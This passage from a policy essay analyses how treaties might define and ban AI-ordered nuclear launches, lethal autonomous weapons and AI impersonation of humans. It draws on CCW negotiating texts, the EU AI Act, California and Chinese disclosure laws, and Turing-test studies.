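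Jiang's first line is the narrow ban again, and "independently" is as open to argument as "autonomously". Unlike the official wordings, the lines on cyberattacks protect the other side's NC3 as well as regulating a state's own. A state that suddenly loses its warning satellites may conclude that a nuclear attack has begun, whatever the cause of the loss. Sisson's rule is a conduct rule, and the act it covers, authorising an attack, is recognisable. The systems it protects are harder to identify. Some networks carry both nuclear and conventional traffic, and states keep the details secret, so an attacker may not know that a target belongs to the other side's NC3. A rule limited to systems that the attacker knows to be part of NC3 would be clearer but would protect less.

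Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The dialogue's American and Chinese teams have already compiled parallel lists of definitions, including Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, so that each side would know what the other meant. Negotiators would still have to settle any disagreements these lists reveal.

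### An illustrative treaty clause

The clause below is the author's illustration, and no state has proposed it. It covers only the narrow ban and is meant to close the gaps that the hard cases reveal.

> 1. No State Party shall launch or detonate a nuclear weapon unless a person whom that State has authorised to order the attack has done so.
> 2. If the order depends on a condition, the attack may proceed only after a person with the authority to decide whether the condition holds has determined that it does.
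> 3. No State Party shall deploy equipment that it has designed or configured to issue a launch command without the order and any determination that paragraphs 1 and 2 require.
> 4. After launch, a weapon may guide itself to a target that the order covers.

The clause binds states, which would have to pass the duty on to their armed forces. It covers nuclear weapons and the equipment that can launch them. Drafters could borrow the definition of a nuclear weapon from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans these weapons in Latin America. The clause never mentions AI, so a Dead Hand system is unlawful whether it is made of relays or neural networks. The clause bans two acts, launching without a human order and deploying equipment meant to do so. The second ban matters because a state breaks the first only by launching, when it is too late. Research and the use of AI in early warning remain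 lawful.

The threshold is whether a human gave the order, which can be established without laboratory tests of an AI system's abilities. However, the clause sets no standard for the quality of the order, so a leader who approves an AI recommendation after 30 seconds complies with it. Paragraph 2 comes closest to setting one, because the person who judges the condition must have the authority to find that it does not hold. That authority can be checked in the person's written instructions, which is easier than establishing whether the judgment was "meaningful". Paragraph 2 would make the signed order with the three cities unlawful if software alone decided whether they had been destroyed. The British letters would remain lawful as long as a commander makes the judgment.

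Paragraph 4 exempts guidance, and this exemption covers ballistic missiles and a Poseidon that a person has sent against a named port. A Poseidon programmed to attack when it loses contact would break paragraph 3. The draft is weaker on accidents. A launch caused by a wiring fault does not break paragraph 3, because nobody designed or configured the equipment to launch that way, and lawyers could argue over whether a state "launches" a missile that fires by itself. If negotiators want to cover such accidents, they should say so in the text, much as the delegates in Vienna defined "specifically designed".

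To settle a dispute, the parties would need to see the orders, the instructions to the people involved, and the design and settings of the launch equipment. For Perimeter, they would need to know whether the officers in the bunker may decline to fire and whether anyone can set the system to bypass them. Both questions have definite answers, but Russia is unlikely to show foreign inspectors the documents and equipment that would reveal them.

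## Lethal autonomous targeting

The second example on the Global Call's list is weapons that kill people without meaningful human control. Banning them is harder to draft than a ban on nuclear launch by AI. As far as anyone knows, no state lets a machine order a nuclear strike, but armed forces have for decades used conventional weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. A treaty would have to distinguish the autonomous weapons that states intend to keep from those they might give up.

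Diplomats have worked on the wording since 2017 in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group meets in Geneva under the CCW, the treaty that also bans blinding lasers, and decides by consensus. Its latest mandate was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, guided the talks with successive drafts known as the rolling text, and the group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the report describes LAWS. Delegates call this description a "characterization", which allows them to agree on it without accepting it as a legal definition.

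### The definition word by word

The table compares the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, with the adopted paragraph, which the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The last row also uses the chair's explanation on the day of adoption, taken from an automatic United Nations transcript.

| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
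|---|---|---|
| The system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A combination of weapons and components "operating together" |
| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | Only in the name | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
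| Targets that people choose | A system stays inside the definition if people set the target parameters | The same, but a system falls outside if people choose the specific target or "specific group of targets" |

"Functionally integrated" limited the definition to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon. Some delegations found the phrase ambiguous, and the chair replaced it with "operating together", which he said meant the same thing. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a server may classify it and a second drone may attack it, and an hour later different machines may do the same jobs. They all operate together, so nobody can list the parts of the system in advance. Additional Protocol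 I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, and under the new wording they might have to review sensors and software that are not weapons.

In September 2025 delegates also disagreed over whether "identify" belonged beside "select and engage", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The December draft restored the word, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Neither report explains how "identify" differs from "select". Presumably a machine identifies an object when it recognises it as the kind of thing to attack, and selects it when it settles on attacking that one. Because "and" joins the verbs, a weapon must do all three to meet the definition, so adding "identify" narrows it. If an analyst marks twenty vehicles in an image as enemy tanks and a swarm of drones decides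 which of them to hit, the drones select and engage, but a person has done the identifying, so a state could argue that the swarm falls outside the definition. In most weapons the distinction matters little, because software that attacks whatever matches its target profile identifies and selects in one step.

The phrase "capable of" matters more. The chair put on record that it governs everything after it, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. A weapon with an autonomous mode therefore meets the description even if its owner never switches that mode on. The test for blinding lasers, by contrast, depends on what a weapon is "specifically designed" to do.

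Opponents of the word "lethal" argued that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of the weapon, and that the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality. The chair at one point defined the word as "the capacity to cause death to a person", then dropped the definition in December. The argument resumed in the session of 1 September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Greece and Israel wanted the words "with lethal force". Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and several states preferred plain "force". The adopted phrase, "results in loss of life", would on its own cover a weapon only when it killed somebody, but the chair's reading of "capable of" and a subparagraph about uses that kill nobody both prevent this. Only weapons that cannot kill are excluded, and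 few weapons that fire bullets or explosives are in that group.

The new exclusion in the last row is the biggest change. Norway understood it to cover, for example, one enemy vehicle with a known number plate or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". In Norway's view, three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not count as a specific group, because the members must be together in space and time. Three days later the chair recorded the group's understanding that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the machine picks its own targets.

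The chair did not repeat Norway's condition that the targets be close together. If a commander loads photographs of 500 named fighters into a drone, which then searches a city for their faces, the drone is a LAWS on Norway's reading. Under the chair's definition, however, a state could argue that its personnel had determined every target, so the drone falls outside the definition and every rule that depends on it. This is a serious gap, since a machine that hunts people down by itself is close to what campaigners most want to ban. One sentence could close it, for example by requiring that a person has located the targets and not merely named them.

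The older American definition, in the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (first issued in 2012), is shorter. As quoted by the website AI Consciousness Tracker, it covers a weapon that, "once activated", can "select and engage targets" without further operator involvement. It does not require the weapon to "identify" targets or to be lethal, and "once activated" marks the point after which nobody intervenes. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The GGE's new exclusion closely resembles that category.

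China proposed something much narrower in a 2018 working paper, which listed five characteristics:

- enough payload to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- an ability to learn and to extend its functions beyond what people expect

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the definition covers almost nothing that an army would want, because commanders have little use for a device that nobody can stop and that attacks indiscriminately. China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up any of its own programmes.

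### Five weapons tested against the definitions

None of the five weapons below meets all of China's criteria, so the table leaves them out.

| Weapon | December 2025 | September 2026 | US directive of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition searching an area for radars | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Pressure mine | Doubtful | Doubtful | Outside, by express exclusion |
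| Drone that finishes its attack after losing its link | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
| Software that proposes targets for a person to approve | Outside | Outside, unless the crew can switch off the approval step | Outside |

A loitering munition circles until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on their source. If the crew launch it over an area where they expect radars, they choose the category of target and the munition selects the specific one. If they have already located a radar and send the same munition against it, the September text no longer covers the munition. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, but its main exclusion depends on how the weapon is used, so the same munition can be covered on one mission and not on the next. This is tolerable in a rule for commanders, who know how they chose the target, but it would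 not work in a rule on manufacture or export, because manufacturers and exporters do not know how their customers will choose targets.

The December draft contained such a rule, on weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Negotiators deleted it, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 that compares the final report with the chair's June 2026 draft.

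The GGE's definition clearly covers the Phalanx gun, which many warships carry. In automatic mode, the gun's radar detects an incoming missile, and its computer assesses the threat and opens fire. The gun is meant to destroy missiles, but it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, and the definition applies regardless of a weapon's purpose. Banning everything the definition covers would therefore remove a warship's last defence, which few navies would accept.

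*Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among autonomous defensive systems, though it seems odd to say that a spring under a pressure plate identifies and selects anything. Whether such weapons are autonomous came up indirectly in Geneva, when some states wanted the new exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the moment of the attack. China objected that weapons that activate passively, so that nobody can know the moment beforehand, have existed since the First World War. The addition would have brought many weapons that China regards as non-autonomous into the definition.

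A mine that detonates for a tank's engine but not a bus's is harder to classify, because it identifies its target. The GGE's text sets no threshold separating this kind of mine from one triggered by a spring. The American directive avoided the problem by excluding mines, and a treaty could do the same, since other agreements already regulate them.

Suppose a drone pilot marks a tank on a screen, jamming cuts the link, and the software keeps tracking the tank and completes the attack. A person has identified and selected the target. Now suppose the tank drives under some trees beside two other tanks and the drone hits the wrong one. If the software can only follow the object the pilot marked, the drone has malfunctioned. If it can look for a new tank after losing the first, it can select a target and falls inside the definition. The two drones may look identical from outside, but the software's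 design documents would show whether it can look for a new target.

Software that proposes targets falls outside the definition because a person's approval is an intervention. SIPRI reached the same conclusion about an earlier version of the rolling text, citing the decision-support systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza as an example. The words "capable of" complicate this slightly, because if the crew can switch off the approval setting, the whole network can attack without approval. If they cannot switch it off, an officer who approves each target after a few seconds keeps the software outside the definition, and that approval is subject to the ordinary law of war but not to the new standard of control.

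### The standard of control

The definition of LAWS does not itself forbid anything. Campaigners want to forbid the use of LAWS without "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve each attack (a human in the loop), because that would rule out the autonomous use that the definition describes. It must require something less, and states disagree about how much less. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the Stop Killer Robots coalition of campaign groups, ties meaningful control to understanding a system's effects, so an investigator could look for evidence of what the user knew about the weapon.

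The GGE's drafts used "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful". In November 2024 the draft prohibited the use of LAWS without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the draft instead described such judgement and control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of LAWS complied with international law. Under the earlier wording, a commander who used a weapon without the required control broke the rule regardless of the outcome. The later wording makes control a means to lawful use, so a commander whose attack turned out to be lawful could argue that the control must have been sufficient.

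"Meaningful" and "context-appropriate" are both imprecise descriptions of human control. "Meaningful" at least suggests that some control is too weak in any context, while "context-appropriate" allows the required amount to vary without specifying who decides what a context requires.

The nouns "judgement" and "control" are easier to define. According to Hankyoreh 21, Pakistan explained in September 2025 that judgement means answering questions such as whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control, in its explanation, means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. Whether an officer had the power to stop an attack is a question of fact.

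In September 2026 negotiators changed the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the new order "human" might describe only the judgement, which would let software exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) therefore wanted "human" attached to both nouns. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Israel welcomed the change because it thought people could easily read the old phrase as a demand for continuous human control. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that an armed force needs. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because it thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

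The main disagreement was over when people must be able to intervene. One proposal would have required them to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond, which is too short for meaningful intervention, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy. The short response time is a strong objection to a single rule for all weapons, but it does not apply to a drone that searches for hours.

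The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This does not always require controlling the weapon directly. A warship's gun would pass this test on an empty sea, where the crew know what is around them, but might fail it near a civilian flight path. This is the most useful of the proposed standards because the parties to a dispute could examine what the crew knew and what limits they had set. However, it does not specify how well the crew must be able to anticipate the effects.

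### Limits without figures

The December draft lists measures to put the standard into practice. States should limit the types of targets, the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and the number of engagements (attacks) that a system can undertake autonomously. States should also keep the system within a defined perimeter and be able to deactivate it "in a timely manner", or else build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

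The draft requires limits on a weapon's hours of operation, area and number of attacks, all of which can be measured, but it sets no values for them. A commander could authorise a weapon to make 10,000 attacks over two years and across half an ocean, and would still have set every kind of limit the draft lists. The ICRC told delegates that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", and that states therefore could not dilute them further without making them meaningless.

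Such a law would have some use. A commander who set no limits would clearly have failed to comply, and one who set absurd limits would have left a record of them. The measures thus contain a workable rule that commanders must decide the limits before the attack, but they do not determine which limits are acceptable.

States agreed on figures for a related problem in the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on landmines. It requires that no more than 10 per cent of scatterable anti-personnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and that a back-up mechanism ensure no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Drafters could replace "in a timely manner" with similar figures.

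Limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, or over what area, could vary with the surroundings. A single figure would work badly, because an hour in a town may be more dangerous than a week in the open ocean. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already has special rules for a "concentration of civilians", and a protocol on LAWS could set a maximum search time within such a concentration. The quantities are clear, but states may be unwilling to agree on figures. Canada said that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations, which would make agreement difficult.

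The final report has fewer limits than the draft. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the cap on the number of engagements was removed, although the ICRC, Egypt, Ireland and Portugal had asked for it. The cap was probably the easiest limit to apply, because it only requires counting. The article also lists the clause on mission parameters among the deletions, but Türkiye's statement on the last day suggests that some version of it was still in the text then.

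### The objection to undefined terms

Russia has long argued that "meaningful human control" is not a legal term and only politicises the talks. The June draft required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their systems work. In September 2026, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear.

A representative of the University of Nottingham answered the next day that the terms were already in use in AI and robotics, and offered definitions fitted to LAWS:

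- Traceability is the recording, preservation and reconstruction of a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- Predictability is reliable anticipation of its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
- Explainability is an understanding of the same things in the same conditions.

The requirement for records that allow investigators to reconstruct an attack is precise enough for a treaty, because investigators can check whether such records exist. The predictability requirement still needs a figure for how often predictions may fail. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic demand on systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but neither said how much would be enough. The explainability requirement is the least precise, because "understanding" doesn't specify who has to understand the system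 or how well.

Italy defended the terms as safeguards against unintended attacks, and Human Rights Watch asked negotiators to keep them. The final report included none of the four. Russia's objection was fair for one or two of the terms, but the group also removed traceability, which it could have defined in a sentence.

The law of war also relies on terms without exact thresholds. It forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, and armed forces apply that rule without a formula. Panama made a related point, arguing that human control was neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion. But states have accepted the rule against "excessive" harm, and military lawyers have had decades to work out what it means in practice, while "context-appropriate" has no such history.

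According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia told the preparatory committee for the Review Conference that human control matters but that each state should decide its forms and methods. A precise standard would take away that discretion, so Russia's position does not call for better definitions.

### Existing law and new prohibitions

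Most of the December draft's prohibitions apply to weapons and attacks that are already illegal. The draft forbids attacks on civilians and the use of LAWS that are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise incapable of complying with international humanitarian law. Because these rules take their content from existing law, they are easy to write but add little to it. Russia and the United States argued in March 2026 that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

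It can be hard to tell whether a prohibition restates existing law or goes beyond it, as one clause showed. The clause banned the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack the user could not anticipate and limit "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). Austria said that this fully reflected existing obligations. Israel disagreed, because in its view the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, not advance knowledge of the weapon's effects. The United States wanted the clause removed because it saw it as duplicating the general duty to use LAWS lawfully. The phrase "as required by IHL" had allowed negotiators to leave this disagreement unresolved, but they deleted the clause.

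Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the report only reflects obligations a state already has, and that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. On that reading, the standard of control would not prohibit anything that is lawful today.

Two proposals in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would change the law. The first would ban the development and use of LAWS that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. At present a machine may lawfully attack an enemy soldier if it distinguishes soldiers from civilians and the attack meets the law's other requirements. The ban would make that illegal. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon could be used without putting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded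 or surrendering, at serious risk of an unlawful attack. The second proposal would allow LAWS to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

The ban on targeting people is easier to define than any of the standards of control. It takes its wording from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and it depends on what the weapon is designed to detect. A munition that targets tanks remains lawful even though it kills the crew, because its target profile represents a vehicle. A drone designed to detect rifles is a harder case. Hankyoreh 21 warns that a system trained to find fighters with rifles might learn to attack anyone holding something long, such as an umbrella or a crutch. Its makers could claim that it targets an object, but the rifle serves as a sign of a person, and "represents" probably covers that. The drafters should make this explicit. Design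 documents and training data would usually settle a dispute over what a profile represents.

The phrase "by nature" is nearly as clear. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a civilian bus becomes one only by use, when it carries troops, and may have stopped being one by the time a weapon reaches it. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to it is a borderline case. Drafters could settle such cases by listing the permitted targets.

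However, both proposals apply only to LAWS. If the drone with 500 faces falls outside the definition because people chose its targets, the ban on targeting people does not cover it. Negotiators would have to fix the exclusion in paragraph 25 before this ban, the clearest of the proposed prohibitions, could apply to such a drone.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the GGE's report. Human Rights Watch had judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiations. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru drafted a mandate for negotiations in 2027 and 2028 that would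 end with a "draft protocol". Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the negotiations to finish within a year.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. States disputed the word "negotiate", which would have implied a treaty, and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia had already told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions or restrictions.

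The same states had adopted paragraph 25 by consensus eleven weeks earlier, so disagreement about what a lethal autonomous weapon is did not cause this failure. But they had adopted it as a non-binding description, and Türkiye said explicitly that its consent depended on this. A state loses nothing by accepting a loose phrase on those terms, but it would have more reason to contest "operating together" or "specific group of targets" if the words decided which of its weapons were illegal. Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations.

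## AI that passes itself off as human

Rules on impersonation are further along than rules on nuclear launch or autonomous weapons, because the European Union, California and China already have binding laws that require some AI systems to identify themselves. Treaty drafters can borrow from these laws, although the laws differ on what triggers the duty and who has to carry it out. Drafters would also have to define "impersonation", since the word covers several acts that need different rules.

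### Undisclosed AI, copies of people and unlabelled media

An AI system can hold a conversation without revealing that it is an AI. People can also use AI to copy a particular person, as fraudsters do when they clone a relative's voice and phone for money, or they can publish a synthetic picture, recording or article without a label. These acts often occur together, but they don't have to. A helpdesk bot that calls itself Emma may hide that it is an AI without copying a particular person. A clone of a politician's voice may announce that it is artificial and then say things the politician never agreed to. An unlabelled fake photograph of a flooded street involves no conversation and doesn't copy anyone.

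The Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" and do not disclose that they are AI. An AI clone of a politician would comply if it admitted to being artificial, and an AI-generated photograph would comply because nobody interacts with it. The word "users" narrows the prohibition further. If a customer's AI agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the user is the customer, who knows about the AI, and not the waiter who answers the phone. Replacing "users" with "people" would protect the waiter too.

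*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the article on the OECD's website, uses the same word for copying a person. Its example of a use red line forbids anyone to direct an AI system to mimic a person, because this enables fraud and damages reputations. A separate example, of a behaviour red line, says that a system must never claim to be a real person or suggest that it has a physical presence. This rule concerns undisclosed AI, but it forbids false claims and does not require a system to say that it is AI, so a system that never raised the subject might comply.

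California has mostly regulated the three acts separately. According to *California Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the governor signed separate bills in 2026 on digital replicas of real people, on advertisements with synthetic performers who resemble no identifiable person, and on disclosures embedded in AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act partly merges copies of real people with unlabelled media. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic face that belongs to nobody can count as a deepfake. The Act requires deepfakes to be labelled, but this duty does not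 mention consent, which a treaty rule against copying people would presumably need to do.

### Intent, belief or a flat duty

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, but did not move this date, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The only related extension gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

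The duty in Article 50(1) applies whatever the provider's intentions, with two exemptions. One covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent. The other applies when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission wants regulators to limit this second exemption to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but an ordinary helpdesk bot or a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not.

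California's bot law, in force since 2019, depends on intent. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law by using a bot online if they intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity and to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. A bot that poses as a saleswoman but describes a car accurately may therefore be lawful. A person who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

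The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a clear notice if a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. A law signed on 28 September 2026 covers some of the exempted customer-service bots. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), which reproduces the text, businesses with annual revenue above $500 million may not represent a customer-service chatbot as human, and must give notice if the chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person.

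China imposes a flat duty to label AI output. The Cyberspace Administration of China's labelling measures, in effect since 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels on several kinds of AI output, including text from chatbots that imitate people, as well as hidden marks in the file's metadata. A provider may omit the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The agency's December 2025 draft on human-like interactive services would go further by requiring services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally to tell users prominently that they are not talking to a person.

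| Law | Test | Who must act | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Flat duty to inform | Provider | Obvious AI; authorised criminal investigation |
| California bot law | Intent to mislead about identity and content | Person using the bot | Any purpose other than a sale or a vote |
| California companion-chatbot law | Reasonable person's belief | Operator | Customer service, some game characters, simple voice assistants |
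| California customer-service law | Flat ban on claiming to be human; reasonable person's belief for the notice | Large business | Smaller businesses; hospitals' care-related communications |
| China's labelling measures | Flat duty to label | Provider, platform and publishing user | Unlabelled output on request, under conditions |
| China's draft on human-like services | Flat duty to inform | Provider | Services without emotional interaction |

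### Five conversations

**An email that AI drafts and a person sends.** A sales manager asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a customer, changes a line and sends it. The Global Call's wording does not apply because the customer is dealing with the manager. Article 50(1) does not apply either, because it covers only direct interaction with an AI system. California's bot law covers automated accounts, which LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) describes as those where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not a person's. The manager's account does not fit that description.

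The answer is less clear if the manager approves 400 replies an hour. The European Commission requires that people have "properly reviewed" such messages, and warns that the possibility of human review does not by itself remove the duty. It doesn't explain what proper review of a private message involves, but for published articles it requires the reviewer to examine the substance, not just check the spelling. Drafters could apply that standard to messages too. People could still dispute whether a manager had really reviewed a message, as they can when someone approves a weapon's target, but an investigator could at least ask how long each review took and how often the manager changed anything.

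Suppose a bank's AI answers the phone, a clerk takes over for the difficult part, and the AI returns to confirm an appointment. Under the Commission's reading, the bank's supplier must ensure that the AI's parts of the call are disclosed. If the clerk stays on the line and reads out answers that software suggests, the supplier has nothing to disclose, because the customer is talking to the clerk. California's bot law probably wouldn't cover any of the call, since it covers online accounts that are almost entirely automated. The new customer-service law depends on whether the business uses a chatbot to serve customers, so the clerk's share of the call makes no difference. The customer-service law is the better model for a treaty, because a business could otherwise escape the rule by adding a little human work.

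A user asks a chatbot to role-play a ship's captain, then asks the captain where he was born, and the chatbot answers "Bristol". Under the Global Call's wording, the chatbot has deceived nobody, because the user set up the fiction, and no reasonable person would believe the captain was real. But the behaviour red line in the OECD site's article bars a system from claiming to be a real person even when instructed to, so it would forbid the answer if it counts as such a claim.

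The user might also ask the captain, "Are you human?" The Commission expects systems to disclose that they are AI whenever anyone asks about their nature, and it has not written an exception for fiction. This sometimes interrupts a game, but it protects users who have lost track of what is real. A looser rule would require a truthful answer only to a sincere question, and someone would have to judge from the transcript whether the question was sincere. The stricter rule is easier to apply, and the chatbot can resume the game after answering.

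A system complies with the Global Call's wording once it has disclosed that it is AI, even if the conversation goes on for months and the user forgets the notice. The Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice and AI companions, but sets no interval. It is more specific about what does not count as a notice, such as a line in the terms and conditions or the word "assistant".

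California's 2025 companion law did set an interval, requiring a reminder at least every three hours if the operator knew that the user was a minor. The legislature deleted that clause in a law signed on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027 operators must instead remind children "periodically during extended interactions". The new wording is vaguer, but the same law limits children to one-hour sessions by default, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after signing, so the old rule will probably lapse six months before its replacement begins. China's draft requires reminders at first use, at each new login and when a user shows signs of dependence, and a prompt to take a break after two hours. A treaty could also set an interval, and checking whether an operator had kept to it would not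 require testing the model.

A shop might license a chatbot that tells users it is AI, then hide that notice. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act binds the provider and puts no duty on a business that only uses the system. If the shop alters the system and offers it under its own name, it may become a provider itself. Otherwise, a regulator would have to argue that the original provider should have made the notice harder to remove, or turn to consumer law, which prohibits misleading omissions. California's companion chatbot law avoids the problem by binding the operator, who controls what users see. China's labelling measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete or conceal a label, but the word "maliciously" makes a violation depend on intent.

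A treaty could close this gap by requiring developers to build in the notice and whoever puts the system in contact with people to keep it there. The Commission has already dealt with a related difficulty, that a developer may not know whom an AI agent will contact. If the agent could plausibly reach outsiders, the developer must design it to disclose what it is and on whose behalf it acts.

### Whether people can tell

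The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested whether people can recognise an AI in conversation, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person. Participants guessing at random would pick the AI half the time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human-like persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the same instructions. GPT-4o, without a persona, scored 21%, and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, scored 23%.

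A score of 73% means that participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Without the persona, the same model scored only 36%, so whether a system passes for human depends partly on its instructions, which an operator can change quickly. The participants also knew that one of their partners was an AI and were trying to identify it, whereas someone who rings a helpdesk has no particular reason to be suspicious. On the other hand, the conversations lasted only five minutes, and a longer one might reveal that a system is an AI. All these models are now far behind the best available.

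An earlier and much larger experiment, *Human or Not?* (Jannai and colleagues, 2023), had more than 1.5 million people chat for two minutes with either a person or an AI and then guess which it was. They guessed correctly in 68% of all chats, but in only 60% of chats with an AI.

Under a flat duty, the provider must give the notice whether such experiments find that the system fools three in four users or none. An investigator only has to check whether the provider gave it, so this red line doesn't need a capability threshold, unlike a ban on superhuman persuasion.

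California's reasonable-person test depends partly on whether people mistake the AI for a human. If an AI without a persona fools about a third of people who are actively looking for it, it is hard to say whether it would mislead a reasonable person. The statute gives no percentage, and two operators of the same model could get different results under the test because they wrote different instructions. The EU's exemption for obvious AI raises a similar question, but the provider has to show that the exemption applies, so doubtful cases end in disclosure. Treaty drafters could drop the exemption. A few people would then see a notice they did not need, but that is a minor drawback, and nobody would have to judge what users believed.

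### What enforcement has shown so far

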